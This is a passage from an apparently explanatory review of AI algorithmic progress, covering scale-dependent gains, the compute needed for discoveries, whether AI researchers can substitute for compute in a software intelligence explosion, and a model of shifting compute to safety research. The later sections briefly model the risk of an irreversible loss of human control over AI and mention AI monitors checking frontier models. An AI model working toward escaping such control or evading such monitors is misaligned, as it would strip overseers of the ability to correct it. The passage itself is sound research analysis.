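| Innovation | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the explained gain, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's guidance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
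| Together | About 3,360× | 100% |

The two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, but only about 72 percent of the full 22,000-fold gain, because a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data and tokenization could account for a factor of up to 5, but Gundlach and colleagues left them out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain.

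MIT FutureTech, the research group behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may come from growing compute rather than from many small innovations. The experiments support this for the transformer, but the size of the effect depends on extrapolating to the 2023 budget, which is roughly 60,000 times the compute of the largest transformer tested. Changing the difference between the two designs' α by 25 percent in either direction can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The paper's abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave an earlier total of 6,930.

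The share that depends on scale is more stable. It stayed above half in all of these variations and was close to 90 percent in the conference abstract. But every version could share an error, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a larger α. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's guidance, which is unclear for many models.

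Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the share may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit of mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10²² operations and another that found 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the benefit grew with scale. Some methods become less useful as scale increases. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training text helped small runs but harmed sufficiently large ones.

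None of this covers reinforcement learning, which has contributed much of the recent progress. Forethought expects it to depend on scale too, because a weak model rarely succeeds at a task, so training has few successes to reward. But nobody has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the ones for LSTMs and transformers.

### Measured progress without new algorithms

A method whose benefit grows with scale can keep raising measured efficiency for years after it was invented. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by a writer with no experience of training language models, gives an example. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, an analyst would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over that period,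 even though the algorithm had not changed.

The rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63 percent may be predicting further gains over a design that has largely fallen out of use.

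The same reasoning implies slow progress for anyone with little compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. They compare this with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

This is hard to reconcile with the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Chinchilla's guidance and the innovations that help at every scale together give less than a 10-fold reduction, even at the much larger compute budgets of 2023. Better data, innovations after 2023 and methods the study didn't include would have to account for the rest. Progress at modest scale may therefore have been considerably faster than the study implies.

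*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks down a similar case. Training nanochat, a small public model, costs about 600 times less than training GPT-2 did, and nanochat does as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software that uses the chips better, and 8 to better data. These are guesses, but they suggest that experiments on a single dataset would find too little progress partly because they miss the gains from better data.

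### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 20 adds nothing more because the training run is too small to benefit.

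The extra quality becomes useful once compute grows:

| | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 10 | C = 100 | C = 200 |
| A = 20 | C = 100 | C = 400 |

A developer that doubles both A and T quadruples capability. Compute alone would have doubled it, and better algorithms alone would have left it unchanged. There is no unique way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms, because half of the final capability depends on having both.

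Analysts usually assume that C = A × T and calculate algorithmic efficiency as C/T. In the bottom row, their estimate rises from 10 to 20 when compute doubles, although A stays at 20. They would therefore credit researchers with a gain that came from using more chips.

If algorithmic changes helped only at larger scales, AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of training compute would soon stop improving capability, however good their ideas were. But many of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested help at every scale.

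Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply based on directed technical change, the economists' term for innovation that responds to incentives, such as which inputs are becoming cheap or plentiful. Compute has grown quickly, so developers have had good reason to look for methods that work in large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cannot rule out such a shift, because they tested methods that the field had adopted while compute was growing.

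The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports the reply. Contestants could not add chips, yet they cut the training time more than 20-fold. Part of that gain came from running the chips more efficiently rather than from doing fewer operations, and contestants could borrow ideas that other people had developed with far more compute. The contest therefore shows that people can find large savings at small scale, but not that these savings would make up for a lasting halt in compute growth.

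### How much compute discoveries have needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

| Innovation | Total operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
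|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a way of rescaling a model's internal signals | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

A quarter of the innovations needed very few computing operations. Methods such as FlashAttention and ZeRO leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so researchers can often test them in short runs, though some tests require many chips at once.

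Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under caps on compute. A cap at the number of operations used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap on hardware speed at that of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

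Inventing an algorithm can take much less compute than getting most of its benefit. The transformer's inventors used about 1/300 of the compute that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model of 2023, but most of the transformer's estimated benefit came from much larger training runs. A cap on compute might have allowed its invention but prevented most of that benefit.

The Chinchilla result was harder to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it came late partly because the mistake it corrected mattered little until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

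Barnett's figures probably understate the compute used to make discoveries. They include only published experiments on successful ideas, and leave out failed ideas, earlier work, later tests at larger scale and methods that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have made the same discoveries by using it more carefully.

Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop them also rose 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, and a compute cap that would have had little effect in the past could become a serious limit. But the amount of compute used doesn't show whether new ideas need larger experiments or researchers run larger experiments because they have more chips.

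### Recognising a good method in a small experiment

Even if small experiments take little compute, they can mislead researchers about which methods will work at scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several methods in two versions of a small language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and scored each method by how quickly it reached the loss of an unmodified model. A score of 2 means the method needed half as many steps as the unmodified model.

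| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the model share some calculations) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Three methods classed as independent of compute, combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A researcher who could train only the smaller model would probably have rejected sparse attention, because it seemed to need twice as much training. In the larger model, it performed about as well as the unmodified version, and may have performed better. Both attention methods finished with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model, which by the paper's own definition should give them scores of at least 1.

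Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip restrictions cannot prevent all algorithmic progress, because the methods in the last row help even small models. But the combined advantage of these methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so calling them independent of compute is questionable. The experiment covered only two model sizes, and training stopped well before the models had finished improving, so the results cannot establish how any of these methods would perform in a commercial model.

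Forethought expects larger training runs to make good methods easier to recognise. Even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so researchers would need less skill to notice its advantage. If so, it would be hard to hold back algorithmic research while compute keeps growing. A cap on training runs would also be more effective than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress imply, because many of the gains in those estimates would not have happened without larger runs.

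### Experiments that could decide the matter

The claim about known methods is fairly cheap to test further. The fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage reaches about 200-fold when the transformer uses 10¹⁹ operations, so an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²¹ to match it. If the LSTM needed only 3 × 10²⁰, the advantage would have stopped growing at around 30-fold, and the extrapolation to 2023 would be badly wrong. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed, the larger LSTM run would cost about $5,000. The full experiment would cost much more, because LSTMs use modern chips less efficiently and researchers would have to tune them at several sizes. Repeating the runs with old and new datasets would also test how much the benefit of better data depends on scale.

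To find out whether compute leads to new methods, a laboratory could give research teams the same total amount of experimental compute but randomly assign some to do only small runs and others to do large ones as well. It would then test every team's best method at several scales. If the teams with large runs found methods that were better at large scale, access to large experiments would have helped them make or recognise discoveries.

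The same experiment could test directed technical change. Within each group, the laboratory could reward half the teams for the best result on a small training budget and half for the best result on a large one. If the teams rewarded for small budgets found much better methods for small runs, past progress would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve without further growth in compute, because their goals would change along with their resources.

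## Whether researchers can stand in for computing power

A laboratory that cannot get more chips may still be able to hire more researchers, or run more AI systems that do research. If better ideas and experimental designs can make up for running fewer experiments, a chip shortage would do limited damage, and AI systems could speed up AI research without new hardware. Otherwise, the extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

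### The constant-elasticity function

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is research output, K is experimental compute, L is the labour of human or AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The function is a kind of average of the two inputs, and ρ controls how much the scarcer one lowers the average.

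The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising firm will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, the form that Douglas and Verstyuk used.

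Suppose compute stays at 1, labour starts at 1 and the weights are equal. Output then starts at 1 and rises with labour as follows:

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.71 (complements) | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (stronger complements) | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

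The four cases differ by a factor of less than 2.5 when labour increases tenfold, and by a factor of 15 when it increases a hundredfold. It could therefore be hard to tell the cases apart by studying ordinary changes in staffing, although they imply very different futures if AI systems greatly increase the supply of research labour.

### What laboratories bought as prices changed

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from laboratories' own choices. They covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one firm in one year. Their first equation follows from the assumption that each laboratory minimises the cost of its research:

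ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of computation. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If laboratories responded by greatly increasing compute per researcher, σ must be high. The constant can differ between laboratories, which allows for lasting differences in how they work.

Whitfill and Wu's data involved a lot of guesswork. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Pay figures came from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. The rest came mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu used cloud rental rates as the price of computation and guessed which chips each laboratory had in each year.

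This equation gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. If researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, laboratories would use about six times as much compute per researcher.

But researchers may need larger experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. That number is proportional to experimental compute divided by training compute, T, and the equation becomes

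ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The estimates from both equations could be biased if a new research technique made staff more productive, which would raise their pay and also let each of them use more compute. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for pay, since wages in a city affect what a laboratory must pay but should not affect how AI research works. The table gives this result and their other checks.

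| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices adjusted | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Using the instrument barely changes either result, but the instrument is much weaker in the second case. The first-stage F-statistic measures how well an instrument predicts the input, and economists often want it to be at least 10. It is 125 with raw compute and 9.9 with frontier-sized experiments.

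Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the last row is different. Its elasticity of 0.89 is just below 1, in the range for complements, and with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could easily be 1. The evidence for strong substitution therefore depends on how one measures the price of compute.

### Why the two estimates differ

The same behaviour can look like substitution or complementarity, depending on how one defines the input. Suppose the price of compute halves while researchers' pay stays the same, the largest training runs grow tenfold, and a laboratory gives each researcher ten times as much compute for experiments.

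If we count raw compute, halving the price led to ten times as much compute per researcher, so σ = ln(10)/ln(2) ≈ 3.3. If we count frontier-sized experiments, each researcher can run as many as before even though each experiment costs five times as much, so σ = 0. Something similar happened in the real data, where compute became cheaper but training runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

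If the raw-compute equation were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ. The large change suggests the equation is missing something. The version with training compute may also be wrong, because developers choose how much training compute to use, and controlling for a choice can introduce a new bias.

The frontier version has a more serious problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio *The Information* had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, only the constant in the equation would change, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

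The problem is worst for the frontier version because its input is this ratio. Assuming a constant ratio means assuming that every laboratory could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments in every year. That makes it impossible to measure how laboratories changed that number when prices changed. The estimate then depends only on how headcount varied with prices at a given level of training compute. The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation, but this is not reassuring, because training compute appears on both sides. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

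The ratio seems to vary between developers. According to estimates by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu, R&D compute outside the final training runs cost about nine times as much as those runs at OpenAI and about three and a half times as much at MiniMax. These estimates use a narrower definition of training than *The Information* did, and no comparable series goes back to 2014.

### The argument from fixed compute

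σ matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The main objection to this scenario is that researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work, and testing them takes compute. Better researchers can waste less compute, but once they have removed the waste, further progress takes more experiments, and the number needed keeps growing as the easy ideas run out.

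Tom Davidson considers a more precise version of this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection uses an estimate from American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014), who put σ for labour and capital at about 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. On that estimate, with equal weights, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make algorithms improve at most 2^(1/0.4) ≈ 5.7 times as fast as today. Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times.

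The weight γ makes a large difference to the limit, though Davidson treats it as less important than ρ. When ρ is −0.4, the limit is 56 if γ is 0.2, as in Douglas and Verstyuk's model, and 2.8 if γ is two thirds. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that about two thirds of AI companies' research spending goes to compute, which favours the lower limit.

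Fixed compute also matters if σ is exactly 1 and there is no upper limit. Ho and Whitfill estimate a return to research of just under 1 from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. If AI systems can multiply labour but not compute, only about a third of the research input grows, and the return falls to about 0.3, well below the 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that such calculations have often used conservative estimates of software progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return would be about 0.7, still below 1.

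### Davidson's replies

One of Davidson's replies is that manufacturing is a poor guide. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests that firms eventually find production methods that make better use of their abundant input. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, but they would have to find out which new ways of working succeed, and that could also take experiments.

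Another reply is that studies of factories count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If so, improvements within the human range would already reach the sixfold limit. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model with identical workers misses something important.

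Davidson also disputes that the supply of experiments is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter, and that their number would not rise. Davidson replies that training runs grew faster than the supply of compute over the past decade, so the world's chips could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

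This historical argument has two weaknesses. Laboratories hired many more researchers over the same period, which could have offset the effect of running fewer large experiments. Also, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from running known methods at larger scale, so it is weak evidence of how many new methods researchers found in that period.

Davidson adds that researchers need only one route around the bottleneck. For example, they might learn to predict large runs from small ones, generate better training data or build better tools around existing models. A CES function with a negative ρ excludes such routes because it makes the scarce input essential to all progress.

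Finally, Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, given how much AI researchers could do to improve experiments. Davidson's best guess is therefore that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Davidson says that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, but the results diverge fairly early. With equal weights and 1,000 times the labour, output rises about 32-fold if ρ is 0 and 10-fold if ρ is −0.2.

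Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. Such an explosion would mean at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a similar case, in which 30 AI copies of every employee worked at their company, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would increase research labour 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

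| Researcher | Ordinary progress | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2–2.5× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5–10× |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

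With equal weights in the CES function, 900 times the labour would give a 30-fold speed-up if ρ were 0 and about a 10-fold one if ρ were −0.2. The middle answer in the table, 3.3, corresponds to a ρ of about −0.6, a tighter bottleneck than in manufacturing. Most of these answers suggest a stronger bottleneck than Davidson expects, although his limits are meant to cover smarter researchers as well, and the interviews covered only faster and more numerous ones.

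The researchers disagreed most about how much compute better planning could save. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5 percent to tenfold. One researcher estimated that allocating staff and chips better would yield a 5 percent gain, while another estimated 10- to 100-fold. Forethought recruited the five researchers through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks their views best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress.

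Abundant AI labour would help most with small experiments, which are usually limited by the time it takes to write the code. One researcher warned that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another thought a company with so much labour would use some of it to earn money for more chips. Computing power would then become less of a constraint over time, but progress would no longer come from software alone.

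Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the usefulness of small experiments as the central disagreement. If the most important methods show their benefit only with a lot of compute, a shortage of compute will limit progress. A reader's reply objects that researchers first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention with roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. On this view, small experiments are useful if they can identify methods that will work at large scale, even if the benefit at small scale is modest. That looks difficult in at least one case, because multi-query attention seemed harmful in Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model.

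### Models without a constant elasticity

Later work has moved away from estimating a single σ. Cunningham and colleagues argue that nobody knows the shape of the function that combines researchers, AI systems and experiments, because it depends on how human and AI researchers differ and on how much intelligence helps research. Their calculation needs only an estimate of how strongly research effort currently responds to AI capability. This avoids extrapolating from manufacturing, but today's estimate cannot be used to predict when a shortage of compute for experiments will begin to weaken that response.

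In Tadepalli's model, AI systems' ability to replace human researchers changes over time as they take over more research tasks. The only compute in the model is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, so it can show whether AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether either could replace experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also point out that many of the usual models predict instant, infinite progress if research labour becomes infinite, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative by Phil Trammell in which the current level of efficiency limits how much a sudden rise in research effort can achieve. This model is more realistic but harder to estimate.

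### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

If talent could easily replace compute, companies with few chips could keep up by having better ideas. MiniMax and Z.ai provide a rough test of this, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks within months of o1's release. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. DeepSeek's researchers have also invented efficient methods, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a way to do reinforcement learning that needs less computing power.

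But other developers' work accounts for part of the catching up. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, its rivals knew the approach was worth pursuing. Copying can be quick even when little has been published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A company that copies a method still has to run experiments to find out how to make it work. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

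Distillation gives developers with little compute a larger advantage, because they can train on the outputs of models that cost far more to build. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation may reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. A fivefold saving would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in compute to a twofold one.

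Distillation works less well for very small models. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

Successful copying is weak evidence that researchers can replace compute, because someone else paid for the compute used to develop the copied model or method. The whole field could not progress this way. The companies with fewer chips also have less money for staff, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. The best test of substitution would be a company with little compute and an unusually large number of top researchers, but none of these companies has both.

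As of April 2026, the capability gap between Chinese and American models had stayed roughly constant, according to Epoch AI. The gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gap in total compute had changed little, which would explain the steady capability gap. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

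A roughly steady gap fits almost any value of σ, because neither side's inputs changed much relative to the other's. The next few years could be more informative. Epoch AI thinks American data-centre construction and chip export controls may widen the compute gap. If Chinese models kept pace anyway, and distillation did not explain it, the case that researchers can substitute for compute would be much stronger.

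### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would measure what extra researchers add when they are already plentiful relative to compute. A laboratory could do this with AI agents as part of the randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose. With equal weights, a 1 percent increase in labour initially raises output by 0.5 percent in every version of the CES function. After labour has grown tenfold and compute has stayed the same, the predictions are far apart:

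| σ | Gain in output from 1 percent more labour |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 0.50% |
| 0.71 | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 0.09% |

The experiment would have to measure progress that carries over to large models. Otherwise the results could show strong substitution only because the agents had chosen problems that need little compute. Testing the agents' best methods in frontier-sized runs would show whether they carry over, but it would be very expensive.

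It would also help if laboratories published their yearly spending on experiments, final training runs and research staff. Whitfill and Wu could then replace the assumed ratio of one third with real figures and estimate both equations again. Figures from 2025 onwards would be especially useful, because AI has made some research labour much cheaper. As labour gets cheaper, its share of research spending should grow if labour and experiments are substitutes, and the share going to experiments should grow if they are complements.

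Labour in this test has to include both staff pay and the cost of running AI researchers. The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding has risen 100-fold, but that alone doesn't show whether researchers can stand in for computing power, because the coding agents may be replacing programmers' work rather than experiments.

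## Whether safety work slows or speeds capability progress

A developer that moves chips or staff from capability research to safety research will probably improve its models more slowly, at least at first. But some safety methods also make models more useful, which can speed progress. Safety work can also uncover problems serious enough for a developer to stop a training run or cancel a release. The net effect depends on how large these effects are and on what the developer gives up to do safety work.

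### Competition for compute and staff

As Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity, so any chip used for a safety experiment could have gone to other work. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

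The competition for staff is smaller in scale. Only about 600 people worked in technical safety in 2025, so moving all of them to capability work would add little to the headcount of the leading laboratories, though their skills may be scarce enough to make their contribution larger than their share of the staff.

Faster capability progress can also reduce safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, safety researchers can use each generation for only half as long. Less safety work will then be done by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. Racing also gives developers a reason to assign more of their people and AI systems to capabilities.

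### A model of who gives up compute

Gan's model follows one developer through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer's compute doubles every six months and has three uses:

| Use | Share at full speed | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | Faster progress through the takeoff period |
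| Safety research | 5% | Knowledge that reduces later danger |
| Customers | 45% | Services, which improve with more compute and better models |

Two equations describe the research:

pace of capability = φ × (xK)^ε

growth of safety knowledge = σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

K is total compute, and x and s are the shares that go to capability and safety research. φ is the productivity of capability research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. The elasticity ε is 0.5. σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds when its share is 5 percent. Half of this knowledge comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute.

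In the model, the danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Part of this danger builds up each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability. Accumulated safety knowledge S multiplies both parts by e^(−S), so adding ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to S halves the danger. Slower development means more months of exposure at each capability level, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the next level.

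The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the three shares and the elasticity, and sets σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent.

An imaginary regulator then tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe. In the main case, the regulator must not reduce the services customers would have received during the takeoff period by more than 11.5 percent, or delay any milestone by more than 12 months. The regulator can take the extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research.

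If customers pay, every capability arrives on its original date. If capability research pays, each milestone comes later, and the extra time makes each unit of safety compute reduce danger by 25 percent more. But the delay also costs customers something, because they wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period. At that point capability research stops and its chips become free. Which source is cheaper depends mainly on whether those chips can then serve customers:

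| Chips freed at the end | Danger removed per unit of lost service, customers pay | Danger removed per unit of lost service, capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| All can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff period. Below that break-even point, capability research should contribute too.

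This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Capability research is the better source of compute in every case if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute or if its elasticity is below 0.31, because cutting it then causes little delay. The assumption about customer services matters even more. Gan assumes that their value rises with the square root of their quantity. If it rises with the fourth root, the compute should always come from capability research. If the relationship is linear, it should come from customer services even if customers can never use the freed chips.

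According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent is above the 64 percent mark, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. This is weak support, because the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, and the true share for capability research could be below 64 percent.

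Safety research reduces risk more when it is done early, because the knowledge gained also protects against later dangers. If customers pay for a constant 14.8 percent share of compute for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. A developer that starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share later lowers the chance to 51 percent, with the same loss of services.

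These results all depend on σ, the productivity of safety research. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured σ in units of danger. If σ were less than about a sixth of the assumed value, taking compute from capability research would remove less danger than taking it from customers, because the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning.

### Moving five points of compute to safety

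Suppose the developer cuts capability research from 50 to 45 percent of its compute and doubles safety research from 5 to 10 percent. Customers keep their 45 percent. The immediate pace of capability research, relative to before, is

(45/50)^0.5 ≈ 0.95,

a fall of about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3 the fall would be 3 percent, and with an elasticity of 1 it would be 10 percent. Safety learning speeds up by a factor of

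½ + ½√2 ≈ 1.21.

Doubling safety compute raises learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning does not depend on compute and the rest has diminishing returns.

With compute doubling every six months and an elasticity of 0.5, research capacity doubles every twelve. The takeoff period then lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/0.95.

T is about 18.6 months, a delay of 18 days. If compute were not growing, the delay would be almost a month. Safety knowledge ends at 1.93 instead of 1.55, which makes the danger at the final level of capability about a third lower. Roughly five sixths of this improvement comes from the extra safety compute and the rest from the extra time.

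If customers had given up the five points instead, capability would have advanced on schedule, and customers would have lost about 6 percent of their services during the takeoff period (1 − √(40/45) ≈ 0.06).

The sum leaves out researchers, although safety compute is of little use without people or AI systems to run the experiments. It also leaves out the difference between cutting final training runs and cutting experiments, and the effect of rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models three competing developers and finds that when one slows down, the others slow down too, but by less. One developer's restraint therefore reduces the danger much less than a common rule would.

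The sum also omits monitoring. OpenAI now uses AI models to check what its most capable models do during training and testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If all capability research had the same overhead, a fixed budget would support 1/1.2 ≈ 83 percent as much research, and the pace of progress would fall by about 9 percent. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because much research compute is not monitored inference.

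### Safety methods that make models more useful

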